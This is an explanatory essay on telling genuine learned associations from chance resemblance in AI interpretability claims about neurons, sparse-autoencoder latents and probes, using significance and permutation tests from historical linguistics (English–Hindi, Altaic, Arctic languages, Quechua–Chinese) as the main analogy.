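# How to tell real learned associations from chance resemblance in interpretability claims

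## What it means to say that a model links something to a concept

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Many of its findings are claims that a part of the network, or a string of letters typed into it, stands for some concept. For example, a researcher reads a few dozen passages that activate one component, notices that most of them mention bridges, and labels the component "bridges". The label may be right, but the match could also be luck, because a large model has hundreds of thousands of components, there is a concept for nearly everything, and people accept quite distant resemblances.

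Historical linguists, who study how languages change and which ones share an ancestor, also have to tell real connections from chance resemblance. Even unrelated languages tend to share a few words that sound alike and mean the same thing, so some linguists have built statistical tests for whether two languages share more of these words than chance would explain. These tests can be adapted to neural networks.

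### Tokens, neurons and latents

A language model works on tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. Software called a tokenizer first splits the text into these tokens, so an invented word usually reaches the model as several fragments, some of which also appear in real words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. Anyone with access to the model can print them, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes them as opaque to a human reader in that raw form. What each layer adds depends on the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Before training, the weights are random. An untrained network still turns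 text into activations, but training has not shaped how it does so.

The simplest claims are about a string of text and can be made without examining the model's internals. For example, someone types a made-up word into the image generator DALL-E 2, gets pictures of birds, and concludes that the word means "birds" to the model.

A neuron is one small computing unit inside a layer. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define it by its output, a single number called its activation. Researchers say that the neuron fires when this number is far from zero. The neuron then multiplies its activation by its own fixed list of numbers and adds the result to the model's running total, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. So a claim about a neuron can concern what makes it fire or what it adds, and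 these can differ. Their companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), gives an example from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 adds "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or about the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when this neuron fires does not mention John.

For some years many researchers thought neurons were the wrong thing to study. Anthropic (2023) gave the usual reason, that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. A common example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The remedy was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent and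 has its own direction and activation on each input.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, has a page for one of 24,576 latents in a dictionary made from the small model GPT-2. The tokens that this latent makes most likely to come next are "liness" and "clean", so "cleanliness" seems an obvious label. The page also lists the tokens that the latent makes least likely, including "yip", "sson" and "uld", which don't suggest any obvious label.

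Interest in neurons has recently revived. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers, Cammarata included, misread the old evidence against neurons, and Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons in a recent Qwen model have one main function. Whether they are right hardly matters for the question of chance, so from here on "unit" means either a neuron or a latent. A "label" is the concept that a person or an automated system says a unit or string stands for. Automated systems now write most labels, because nobody can describe tens of thousands of latents by hand. One language model is given the passages that activate a latent and writes a description. A second step scores the description by how well a model can use it to predict where the latent is active.

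To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a concept, such as whether a film review is positive, then trains a simple classifier to predict it from the model's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it.

### Four ways to get a match

In *Similarities and language relationship*, Johann-Mattis List (2017) attributes similarities between languages to coincidence, human nature, contact between speakers, or a shared ancestor. Dimmendaal uses much the same list in a textbook chapter on comparing languages. Each of these sources has a counterpart in neural networks.

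Coincidence is the simplest explanation for a resemblance. Modern Greek *theós* and Spanish *dios* both mean "god" and sound much alike, but List traces them to the older forms *thehós* and *deivos*, which are less alike. Short words are the most likely to match by chance. *Self-Supervised Lexical Representation Learning for Fast, Large-Scale Phylogenetic Inference* (2026), which compares word forms by computer, found that words for "and" are unusually similar across languages. One reason it suggests is that these words are the shortest in its data, with an average length of 2.8 against 4.65 overall. Similarly, if only five passages are known to activate a unit in a model, they are far more likely to share a theme by chance than fifty would be.

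*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment designed to produce chance correlations. The experiment fed 300 film-review sentences through a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, then looked for correlations between the main directions of variation in each layer and whether the review was positive. Several correlations were nominally significant, although the network had learned nothing. The paper notes that a standard correction for the number of comparisons would remove the effect.

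Other matches between languages are far too frequent to be luck but still aren't evidence of shared ancestry. Chinese *māmā* and German *Mama* resemble each other because infants everywhere begin with sounds like "a" and "m". Linguists call the wider tendency for certain sounds to go with certain meanings sound symbolism. In 1929, the linguist Edward Sapir asked people to guess the sizes of objects named "mil" and "mal", and they took the "mal" to be larger, as *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?* (2025) recounts. In word lists covering nearly two-thirds of the world's languages, Blasi and colleagues (2016), in *Sound-meaning association biases evidenced across thousands of languages*, found that words for "nose" tend to contain an "n" and words for "small" an "i", on different continents and in unrelated families. Hayakawa and Marian (2023), in *Sound-meaning associations allow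 listeners to infer the meaning of foreign language words*, played pairs of opposites from nine foreign languages to people who spoke only English, who guessed the meanings better than chance in every language.

In a neural network, the corresponding explanation is structure already present in the input. Text has regularities of its own, and random weights scramble them without destroying them. The word "awful" starts as an arbitrary list of numbers, but the list is the same every time. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that the automated labels often scored about as well as labels for the trained models. The latents from the random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word *bank*" can be accurate for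 such a latent, and would pass any test against chance, without describing anything the language model learned in training. Similarly, a probe trained on the random BERT could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats these as the hard cases, where an effect is large relative to chance but no larger than in a randomised network.

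English borrowed *mountain* from French, so its resemblance to *montagne* is no accident, but the resemblance does not show that the two languages have a common ancestor. Similarly, a model can respond to a string because it overlaps with known words or word parts. Suppose a model responds to the invented word "glaciorin" with pictures of ice. The tokenizer probably split the word into pieces that include a fragment of "glacier", and the model did learn about glaciers. The association is therefore real and learned, but it belongs to the fragment, so the claim that the whole string has a meaning of its own fails.

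The "cleanliness" latent may also have little to do with hygiene. It promotes "liness", which also ends "loneliness" and "friendliness", and a latent that helps finish the spelling of words would do the same. Checking whether it activates on passages about scrubbing floors that never use the word "clean" would help settle the question.

The remaining possibility is common descent, as with German *Zahn* and English *tooth*, cognates that come from one Proto-Germanic word. The counterpart in a model is a learned association, where the training data led the weights to tie a unit or string to a concept. Resemblance is a poor guide to either. English *horn* and the Hindi word for horn, roughly *sing*, come from the same ancient root, though a listener would be unlikely to guess it. *Beyond lumping and splitting*, a 1999 symposium paper by Baxter and Manaster Ramer, contrasts that pair with English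 *cut* and Hindi *kāṭ-nā*, which mean the same and sound alike but are unrelated. The "John" neuron is a bit like *horn*, because anyone who judged it by its automated description would have missed the link.

### Where the comparison is loose

A neuron and a label such as "John" have no common origin, unlike English *tooth* and German *Zahn*, which descend from the same word. Someone chose the label afterwards, from the whole of English. Sound changes tend to affect a whole vocabulary and leave regular correspondences between related languages, so each pair of cognates helps confirm the next. Interpretability researchers lack this powerful kind of evidence, but they can test the label on new text, or alter the neuron and see whether the output changes as the label would predict.

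"Natural" matches also have a different status in linguistics and interpretability. A linguist tracing ancestry treats sound symbolism as noise, and Baxter and Manaster Ramer left "nose" out of their English–Hindi word list to avoid it. In interpretability, structure that survives in an untrained network is a real property of that network, and Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE might be describing it quite faithfully. It is still an error to report that structure as something the model learned.

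Interpretability researchers have a large advantage over linguists in one respect, because they can easily make a network with the same design and random weights, as well as partly randomised and partly trained versions. Linguists cannot obtain a copy of Hindi that developed with no history. List asked what the null hypothesis for similarities between languages should be, and admitted that he did not know.

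### What a test against chance measures

A null hypothesis is the dull possibility that a test tries to rule out. Take a coin that someone suspects of favouring heads. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The test statistic is a single number computed from the data, here the count of heads in ten tosses, and suppose that it comes to nine. Ten fair tosses can fall out in 1,024 equally likely ways. Ten of those contain exactly nine heads and one contains ten, so a fair coin gives nine or more heads with probability

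(10 + 1) / 1,024 ≈ 0.011.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers usually set a threshold for it before looking at the data, and Baxter and Manaster Ramer used the common threshold of 0.05. By that rule, nine heads in ten tosses count as evidence that a coin is biased, but eight do not, because a fair coin gives eight or more heads with probability 0.055. Some fair coins will still give nine heads, and each of those results is a false positive, meaning that the test indicates an effect that does not exist.

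The figure 0.011 is the probability that a fair coin gives at least nine heads in ten tosses. The probability that a particular coin is fair also depends on how common crooked coins are. They are rare in an ordinary till, so nine heads from a coin found there are still most likely luck. A negative result doesn't show that a coin is fair, either. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time would reach nine heads in ten tosses less than one time in twenty, so this test would nearly always miss it. Baxter and Manaster Ramer likewise argue that a negative result is no evidence that two languages are unrelated.

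### One match out of how many?

All of this assumed a single coin. If you toss 24,576 fair coins ten times each, one for every latent in that GPT-2 dictionary, on average 24 of them will land heads every time. Any one of those 24, shown on its own, has a p-value below 0.001 and looks biased. The p-value is correct, but the coin is still fair, and nobody can see that without knowing how many coins were tossed. The problem is worse for a model's units, because we test a coin only for too many heads, whereas a unit can match any concept that occurs to the person looking. The real number of candidates is therefore the number of units multiplied by the number of concepts, and the number of concepts is usually unknown.

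Brain science has a famous example of this mistake. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the day. They found spots in the fish's brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had checked a great many spots without allowing for how many would match by chance.

Some projects publish the number of results from which a striking example was drawn. The *Neuron Persona Library* artificially pushed each of the 442,368 neurons in the model Qwen3-8B up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, the model replied, "I am a smallpox virus." In total, 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, nearly 4%, named someone or something other than an AI. With that many odd replies, a few are bound to be memorable, so the smallpox reply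 alone is weak evidence of a smallpox neuron. The project reran 580 of the clear personas under varied computing conditions, and 536 reproduced. The rerun is a useful check that the same push still gives the same answer, but it does not show that the neuron has anything to do with smallpox when it isn't pushed.

Looking at a random sample is another protection. Anthropic's catalogue of latents from its model Claude Sonnet is best known for one that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. A commenter on the LessWrong post *i am the golden gate bridge* pointed out that the catalogue also displays 1,000 randomly selected latents from each run, and recommended looking at these to get a sense of how interpretable the average latent is.

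Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made an early case for testable claims in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They complained that researchers often stated no null hypothesis, and that judging pictures by eye invites cherry-picking, deliberate or not. As an example, they took a vague claim about neurons that respond selectively to some feature and improved it in stages. The first version, that such neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions, cannot be wrong because it predicts nothing. The next predicts that researchers should find selective neurons if selectivity matters. This version can be wrong, but Leavitt and Morcos call it weak and ask whether the baseline is the number of selective neurons expected by chance, and whether there is any baseline at all. They then propose a version that can be tested by experiment. If the network needs these neurons to reach its best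 accuracy, switching them off should make it less accurate.

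## How linguists test whether two word lists match by more than chance

English and Hindi descend from the same ancient language, but the relationship is hard to see in their modern forms. In a 1996 textbook, Hock and Joseph asked whether anyone could detect it from those forms alone. They searched dictionaries for similar words and concluded that only about half of the matches would be true cognates. They thought 20 resemblances would clearly be too few and 1,000 would be fairly persuasive, but nobody could say whether 500 would be enough. Baxter and Manaster Ramer replied that a test against chance can answer this kind of question, and their test needed only 33 words from each language.

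### English and Hindi, paired by meaning and at random

The linguists fixed the meanings before comparing any words. They started with the Swadesh list, a standard list of 100 everyday meanings, such as "water" and "two", for which languages seldom borrow words. Another linguist, Jaxontov, had picked out 35 of these as especially basic. They dropped "nose" and "who", the latter because in many languages it resembles "what", so keeping it would count the same evidence twice.

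They compare only the first sound of each word. The linguist Dolgopolsky had sorted consonants into ten classes, grouping sounds that tend to change into one another over the centuries. Two words match if their first sounds share a class. *Full* and Hindi *bharā* match because "f" and "b" are in the same class, but *fish* and *machlī* don't. Words that begin with a vowel or "h" form their own class, so *hand* matches *hāth*. The rule is crude, but a computer can apply it, and nobody can adjust it to make a particular pair match.

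The test statistic is the number of matches when each English word is paired with the Hindi word that has the same meaning. Nine pairs matched: those for "egg", "eye", "full", "hand", "name", "new", "sun", "tooth" and "two".

To find out whether nine matches is a lot, Baxter and Manaster Ramer had a computer shuffle the words and pair them at random, so that the English word for "blood" might be paired with the Hindi word for "tail". The computer did this 1,000 times, counting the matches by the same rule each time. This procedure, called a permutation test, keeps every word and sound in both lists but no longer pairs the words by meaning. If words with the same meaning are no more likely to match than other words, the true pairing should score about as well as the random ones.

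The most common score was four matches, which came up in 255 of the shuffles. Eight shuffles gave nine matches and three gave ten, so 11 out of 1,000 did at least as well as the true pairing. The p-value is therefore about 0.011, well below the threshold of 0.05. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 11 shuffles. Another thousand might easily include seven or fifteen that score as high, but either count would still put the p-value below 0.05.

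Shuffling imitates chance reasonably well because the sounds of most words have nothing to do with their meanings. Kessler (2007), in *Word Similarity Metrics and Multilateral Comparison*, gives the example of "tree", which is *strom* in Czech and *ets* in Hebrew. So if words with the same meaning in two languages sound more alike than words with different meanings, the reason is probably historical, either a common ancestor or borrowing.

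### A formula for the number of chance matches

Linguists can also estimate the p-value without shuffling. There are 33 × 33 = 1,089 possible pairs of one English word and one Hindi word, and r is the number of these pairs that meet the match criterion. They find r by counting the words of each class in each list, multiplying the two counts for each class, and adding up the results.

| First sound | English words | Hindi words | Matching pairs |
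|---|---|---|---|
| p, b, f | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| t, d, th | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| s, sh, z | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| k, g, ch, j | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| m | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| n | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| r, l | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| y | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| vowel or h | 7 | 7 | 49 |
| Total | 33 | 33 | 128 |

In a random pairing, an English word is equally likely to land beside any of the 33 Hindi words. Each of the 128 matching pairs therefore turns up in one shuffle out of 33 on average, and the expected number of matches, written λ (lambda), is

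λ = r / n = 128 / 33 ≈ 3.88,

where n is the number of words in each list. A looser match criterion makes r larger and so raises λ. In this case 49 of the 128 pairs come from words that begin with a vowel or "h", so a match like "egg" or "eye" happens easily by chance.

The Poisson distribution describes how often something happens when there are many opportunities and each one is unlikely to succeed. Telephone calls reaching an exchange in an hour are a standard example. It gives the probability of exactly k matches as

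P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

The probabilities of zero to eight matches add up to 0.982, which leaves 0.018 for nine or more. The shuffles gave 0.011. The formula gives a higher figure because it treats the matches as independent, whereas each shuffle uses every Hindi word exactly once, which makes very high scores a little rarer.

### Nine matches, six cognates

According to Baxter and Manaster Ramer, only six of the nine matches are true cognates: "egg", "name", "new", "sun", "tooth" and "two". The other three match by chance, which is unsurprising because random pairing alone produces nearly four matches. The criterion also missed some real cognates, including the words for "horn" and "know".

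So the test is evidence that English and Hindi words with the same meaning match more often than chance would explain, but it doesn't show which pairs are cognates. Someone who had only these two lists could not tell from the result which of "egg" and "eye" is a cognate.

Baxter and Manaster Ramer go too far when they write that they can now "offer odds of, say, fifty to one" that the languages are related. Those odds also depend on how plausible the relationship was to begin with, as with the coin from the till.

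### Ringe's test of sound correspondences

Some tests look for regular correspondences instead of similar sounds, as the survey *From Isolates to Families* (2025) explains. English "t", for example, often corresponds to German "z", as in *two* and *zwei* or *ten* and *zehn*. The two sounds don't have to be alike, as long as the same pairing recurs.

Don Ringe proposed such a test in 1992. Welby and Whitman, in *Ringe Revisited*, work through it with English and Hawaiian, which most linguists consider unrelated. In a list of 100 meanings, eight of the English words begin with "h" and eleven of the Hawaiian words begin with "l". If the two languages are unrelated, the probability that a given meaning has both is 0.08 × 0.11 = 0.0088, so we should expect 0.88 such meanings in the list. The list has three: "hair" (*lauoho*), "hand" (*lima*) and "hear" (*lohe*).

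The binomial distribution shows how unusual that is. The calculation is the same as for the ten coin tosses, but with 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 0.88% of the time. Ringe counts a correspondence as significant if chance would produce fewer occurrences 99% of the time. English words on the list have 17 possible beginnings and Hawaiian words have nine, so there are 153 correspondences to check, and the final score is the number that are significant.

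Ringe found 16 significant correspondences at the beginnings of words for English and German, seven for English and Latin, and two for English and Turkish, which are not thought to be related. Ringe's method gives a probability for each correspondence but not for the total number of significant ones, which Baxter and Manaster Ramer consider its most serious flaw. With 153 correspondences and a 1% threshold, we might expect one or two to pass by chance. But all 153 come from the same 100 words, so they are not independent, and we can't use the binomial distribution to calculate how often unrelated languages would have four or five significant correspondences.

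The scores also fail to separate related languages from unrelated ones. In an earlier review, Baxter and Manaster Ramer got a score of two for Dutch and Hebrew, which have no accepted relationship. They got only one for Albanian and Welsh and zero for Hebrew and Hausa, although both of those pairs are accepted as related. Welby and Whitman add that English scores nine with both Hawaiian and Navajo, higher than the seven Ringe got for English and Latin.

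That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because Welby and Whitman accepted matches more readily than Ringe did. They accept the three "h" and "l" words because the binomial table gives 0.988, which they round up to 99%. But 0.988 is the probability of three or fewer such words, and the probability of three or more is about 0.06, which is unremarkable. Ringe found no significant correspondences between English and Navajo. Still, the lack of a distribution for the final score is a problem however one counts.

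### Oswalt's shifts and Kessler's shuffles

Linguists can treat the final score like any other test statistic and recalculate it for many wrong pairings of the same words. *A Likelihood Ratio Test of Genetic Relationship among Languages* (Akavarapu and Bhattacharya, 2024) traces this approach to Robert Oswalt, who published it in 1970.

Oswalt's version, the shift test, needs no random numbers. The linguist writes the two lists side by side, then moves the second list up by one place, so that each word faces the word for the next meaning and the top word goes to the bottom. The linguist counts the matches and repeats the shift until the list is back where it started. A list of 100 meanings has 99 wrong alignments, and their match counts show how many matches to expect by chance.

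The shift test is simple, but its result can depend on the order of the list. The English–Hindi list is roughly alphabetical in English, so words that begin alike are often next to each other. If we move the Hindi list up by one place, the Hindi word for "tooth" is paired with *tongue* and the Hindi word for "two" with *tooth*, and both pairs still match. This shift gives ten matches, one more than the correct alignment. Random shuffling avoids the problem because it ignores the order of the list, and it also allows far more than 32 wrong pairings.

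Brett Kessler applied random shuffling to sound correspondences in his 2001 book *The Significance of Word Lists*. According to Kondrak's review, Kessler calculates a single measure of how strongly the sounds of two lists correspond, shuffles the lists many times, and reports the percentage of shuffles with a higher value. The measure can be almost anything, because the shuffles supply the distribution that Ringe's score lacked. Dependence between the correspondences is also no longer a problem, because it is present in the shuffled lists too.

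Kessler tried several measures on 200-word lists from eight languages: English, French, German, Latin, Albanian, Turkish, Hawaiian and Navajo. The method detected the relationship between French and English, which Kondrak thinks traditional methods would be unlikely to establish from the modern words alone. But Kondrak noticed that most language pairs with no known cognates were significant on at least one measure. A researcher who tried every measure and published only the best result could therefore "prove" almost any relationship. Kessler urges researchers to report their unsuccessful tests along with the successful ones.

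Shuffling does not account for words whose sounds and meanings are connected for some other reason, so linguists have to remove these first. Kessler leaves out words that imitate sounds, and grammatical words such as "and", which tend to be short in every language. Linguists also have to remove borrowed words if the aim is to show common ancestry. Kondrak points out that the more a linguist knows about the two languages, the more words they will find reasons to exclude, and the less likely the test is to give a positive result.

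### The Altaic dispute

The Altaic hypothesis is a good example for these tests because linguists have argued about it for decades. Its narrow form proposes that the Turkic, Mongolic and Tungusic families (the last of which includes Manchu) share a common ancestor. The broad form adds Korean and the Japonic family. Most specialists agree that the three core families share too many similar words to be a coincidence, but they disagree about whether the words were inherited or borrowed.

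In *Significance testing of the Altaic family*, Ceolin (2019) compared basic vocabulary from Turkish, Mongolian and Manchu. He used tests based on the work of Oswalt, Ringe, Kessler, and Baxter and Manaster Ramer, and compared only the first sound of each word. Mongolian and Manchu had significant sound correspondences. Turkish and Mongolian had marginally significant similarity, which Ceolin thought might be due to contact between their speakers. Turkish and Manchu did not pass the tests under any condition.

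Kassian, Starostin and colleagues (2021), in *Permutation test applied to lexical reconstructions partially supports the Altaic linguistic macrofamily*, got a more favourable result from a different design. They mostly used proto-languages, which linguists reconstruct by comparing their descendants, instead of modern languages. They compared lists of 110 meanings for Proto-Turkic, Proto-Mongolic, Proto-Tungusic, Proto-Japonic and Late Middle Korean. Their match criterion was stricter, since the first consonants of the two roots had to belong to the same class, and so did the second consonants. For example, the reconstructed words for "stone" in Mongolic (*čila*) and Tungusic (*ǯolo*) match.

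They ran a million shuffles and corrected for making ten pairwise comparisons among the five lists. The three core families all matched one another, with corrected significance at the 0.01 level or better. Japonic matched Turkic and Tungusic, but not Mongolic. Korean matched none of the other families after the correction, though its comparison with Japonic had an uncorrected p-value below 0.05.

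Among several objections to Ceolin's study, Kassian and colleagues argued that a single consonant is too little evidence for a match. Comparing only one consonant would match English *bird* with German *Vogel*, since "b" and "f" are similar sounds. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't invalidate the test, because a loose criterion also produces more matches in the shuffled lists. Its main effect is to make real relationships harder to detect.

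Their complaints about the choice of words are more serious, because shuffling can't correct for a biased list. They say that Ceolin included "man" because both Turkish and Mongolian have *er*, but removed the Manchu word *xaxa*, which doesn't match, on the grounds that it imitates a sound. They also found mistranslations. The Mongolian word given for "earth", *towrog*, matches Turkish *toprak*, but they say it means "dust".

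Using reconstructed languages is risky because linguists often disagree about what the ancestral words were. Akavarapu and Bhattacharya cite Kessler's warning that this lets researchers adjust the lists and so change the result. Kassian and colleagues dealt with one such disagreement by testing two versions of Proto-Japonic, and the same pairs were significant with both. They also reported that only 11 of their 66 matched pairs were false. However, they judged this by an etymological dictionary that assumes the Altaic family exists, so the figure is not independent evidence.

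Kassian and colleagues say that a significant result is a sign of either common ancestry or intensive contact. They consider contact unlikely for Turkic and Japonic because the two were so far apart geographically, but they do not claim to have proved a relationship, which they say requires regular sound correspondences.

### Weighting the meanings and calibrating the result

The test that Kassian and colleagues used also gives some matches more weight than others, as *Circumpolar peoples and their languages* (Starostin, Altınışık and colleagues, 2021) explains. Languages keep the same word for some meanings for thousands of years but often replace the words for others. A match on a stable meaning is more likely to be a real survival, so it gets a higher weight. The test statistic is the sum of the weights of the matching meanings.

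They shuffle the first list many times to get one p-value, then shuffle the second list instead to get another, and keep the larger of the two. The two p-values can differ because the weights are attached to the meanings, so they stay with the words of whichever list is not being shuffled.

Starostin and colleagues applied this test to eight language groups from around the Arctic. Two pairs were significant after correction for the number of comparisons: Chukotko-Kamchatkan and Nivkh, from the far east of Siberia (uncorrected p = 0.00004), and Samoyedic and Yukaghir (uncorrected p = 0.0005).

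They think the first pair probably has a common ancestor, but the second more likely reflects contact. Samoyedic is one branch of the Uralic family. If Yukaghir were related to the family, it should share many words with the other branch that are missing from Samoyedic. But of 43 reliable matches between Yukaghir and Uralic, only eight lack a Samoyedic counterpart, which suggests that Yukaghir borrowed the words from an early relative of Samoyedic. The permutation test could not have shown this, because inherited and borrowed words raise the score in the same way.

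In 2023, Kassian, Starostin and two colleagues published a revised version of the Arctic study that added a calibration step. In basic word lists, some sounds are more common in words for certain meanings, such as "n" in words for "nose". Shuffling destroys this pattern, so even unrelated languages can score higher than their shuffled lists, and their p-values come out too low. To correct for this, the team ran the test on a negative control group of languages that are supposed to be unrelated. The data for this group are in the paper's supplementary materials.

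Calibration adjusts each p-value according to how often unrelated pairs get one that low. If 10% of the unrelated pairs get a p-value below 0.05, for example, then a p-value of 0.05 is adjusted to 0.10. After calibration, the same two Arctic pairs still gave the strongest results.

Controls are hard to find. Kessler notes that no two languages are known for certain to be unrelated, because all languages may have a common ancestor. If some control pairs are distantly related, calibrating on them makes the test too strict.

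In *Reply to Kassian et al. (2023)*, Ceolin (2024) accepted the word lists this time, calling them a valid dataset backed by extensive etymological work. Ceolin objected to the statistics, seeing them as a departure from the significance tests that researchers in this area normally use, and suggested ways to combine and compare the two approaches. The *Journal of Historical Linguistics* printed the Arctic paper and this reply together in Volume 15, Issue 3 (2025), without a further response from Kassian and colleagues.

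### False positives in tests of whole families

All of these tests compare two lists at a time. In 2006, Kessler and Lehtonen extended the permutation test to check whether two groups of languages are related. They averaged the differences between words over every pair of languages from the two groups, and compared that average with the one they got when the meanings were mismatched. Kessler reports that the method detected the relationships among 11 Indo-European languages and among four Uralic ones, but found no connection between the two families.

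Akavarapu and Bhattacharya tried group tests of this kind on three combinations of languages that linguists regard as unrelated, including the Mon-Khmer languages of Southeast Asia with the Mayan languages of Central America. They tested each combination with four measures of word similarity, and 11 of the 12 tests were significant.

The similarities were tiny. By one measure, which compares only the first consonant class, words with the same meaning were between 0.5% and 1.7% more alike than randomly paired words. For accepted families, the figures ranged from 7% to 57%. With so many languages and words, a test can detect very slight regularities, including some unrelated to ancestry.

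Languages in the same family are also not independent evidence. If the ancestor of the Mayan languages happened to have a word that sounded like a Mon-Khmer one, thirty modern Mayan languages may have inherited the coincidence. Akavarapu and Bhattacharya describe shuffling the words within each language. If they shuffled each language independently, the shuffled data would lose these repeated coincidences, and the match in the real data would look stronger than it should.

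Their alternative is a likelihood ratio test. They line up the words of all the languages in a grid, with a row for each language and a column for each sound position, and then fit two family trees to it. One tree assumes that 1% of the columns never change, and the other assumes 6%, since related languages should have more sounds in common. The test statistic is

δ = 2 × ln(L₆ / L₁),

where L₆ and L₁ are the likelihoods of the data under the two assumptions. They then compare δ with its values in artificial data generated from the 1% tree. This test recognised all eight of the accepted groupings and gave no false positives for the three unrelated ones.

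That is encouraging, but three combinations are not many, and one of them had a p-value of 0.065, close to the threshold. Akavarapu and Bhattacharya also chose the 1% and 6% figures by looking at two of the groupings they later tested, one related and one unrelated. All five disputed groupings they tested had p-values below 0.001, even though δ was negative for two of them, meaning that the data fitted the "unrelated" tree better. They treat these two as weakly supported, but anyone who looked only at the p-values would have accepted them.

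### What a failed test does not show

A test can also miss a real relationship between two languages. English and Hindi had nine matching words, but seven would not have been enough, because 74 of the 1,000 shuffles gave seven or more matches (p = 0.074). If either language had happened to replace two of the nine words with unrelated ones, the test would probably have missed their common ancestry.

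Baxter and Manaster Ramer take a negative result to mean only that one way of identifying matches, applied to one set of words, gave no positive evidence. Another criterion or a longer list might give a different result. They add that a negative result doesn't show that the data are random, because data can only be random with respect to a particular null model.

Ringe, by contrast, treated a negative result as a reason to stop investigating. That policy would miss real relationships. Albanian and Welsh scored low, as did Hebrew and Hausa, but linguists have established by traditional methods that the languages in each pair are related.

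Korean's failure to match any of the other Altaic lists is harder to interpret, because nobody knows whether Korean is related to those languages. Kassian and colleagues point out that supporters of the Altaic hypothesis believe early Korean lost many consonants from the middle and end of its words. The test's match criterion needs two consonants, so it would miss related words that had changed in this way. Korean may be unrelated to the other languages, or it may have changed too much for this test to detect the relationship.

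## Deciding in advance what counts as a match

A match criterion that is too strict will miss real relationships, as may have happened with Korean, and one that is too loose will produce false ones. Mark Rosenfelder, who writes about languages online, demonstrated the second problem in *Deriving Proto-World with tools you probably have at home* by taking random Chinese words and looking for similar ones in Quechua, a language of the Andes. Some pairs look convincing, such as Chinese *ren* and Quechua *runa*, which both mean "person". Others are looser matches, such as *lai* ("come") and *riy* ("go"), or *chihfan* ("eat") and *chipay* ("close mouth"). Rosenfelder estimates that with a little ingenuity you can find a match for about half the words.

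He was imitating a list by the linguists Merritt Ruhlen and Joseph Greenberg, who proposed *maliq'a*, meaning "swallow" or "throat", as a word found in language families around the world. Their evidence includes Latin *mulgere* ("to milk"), Saami *mielga* ("breast") and Guamo *mirko* ("to drink"). The vowels can be anything, and the meanings cover at least five body parts and five actions.

### Expected matches between Quechua and Chinese

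In *How likely are chance resemblances between languages?*, Rosenfelder works out how many matches to expect under a fixed rule. He first lists the Chinese sounds he will accept for each Quechua sound. For example, Quechua "p" may match Chinese "p" or "b", and "s" may match any of six sounds. He then counts how often each sound occurs at the start, middle and end of words in sample texts from both languages.

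About 7.94% of the Quechua words begin with "p", and 8% of the Chinese words begin with "p" or "b". A random pair of words therefore matches in this way with probability 0.0794 × 0.08 ≈ 0.0064. Adding up the same product for every Quechua sound gives 0.0931 for the beginning of a word. The middle gives 0.1751 and the end 0.2504, so the probability that all three match is

0.0931 × 0.1751 × 0.2504 ≈ 0.0041,

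or about one in 244.

Rosenfelder then relaxes the rule. If the middle sound of the Quechua word may match either the middle or the end of the Chinese word, the probability rises to 0.0071. If the end of the Quechua word no longer has to match anything, it rises to 0.0285.

These probabilities are small, but a dictionary has many words to compare. If someone compares each of 2,000 Quechua words with the one Chinese word that has the same meaning, even the strictest rule should produce 2,000 × 0.0041 ≈ 8 matches by chance.

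Leeway in meaning adds many more. Someone who accepts m different meanings gets m attempts at each word. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)^m, where p is the probability of a match in a single attempt, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

*A program for simulating chance resemblances* (Rosenfelder, 1999) uses this formula and sets the leeway in meaning at ten, which is no more than the *maliq'a* list allows.

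| What has to match | Probability per attempt | Matches in 2,000 words, one meaning | Matches in 2,000 words, ten meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning, middle and end | 0.0041 | 8 | 80 |
| The same, with a looser middle | 0.0071 | 14 | 140 |
| Beginning and looser middle only | 0.0285 | 57 | 500 |

Chance alone should produce 80 matches under the strictest of these rules, a list that would look impressive. Under the loosest rule, a quarter of the vocabulary matches by chance. Rosenfelder suspects that people who call such lists impossible calculated the odds of very close matches but accepted very loose ones.

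Hubey (1999), in *Critique of an Internet publication on Historical Linguistics*, objects that the attempts are not independent, because a word that has already been matched can't be matched again. Hubey is right, but concedes that this matters little when the lists are long. Small decisions about the rule matter far more. Rosenfelder's first, rougher estimate assumed 14 equally common consonants and five equally common vowels, with three acceptable matches for each sound. It came to 27 in 980, or about 0.028, more than six times the figure from the real sound counts.

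### Common sounds and common concepts

Some sounds match much more easily than others. A Quechua word that begins with "s" has a 23% chance of matching the beginning of a random Chinese word, while one that begins with "r" has a 7% chance. By Rosenfelder's figures, a Quechua word made of "s", "a" and "n" would match about one Chinese word in 48, and one made of "p", "i" and "m" would match about one in 400. Two matches that look equally good can therefore differ a lot as evidence.

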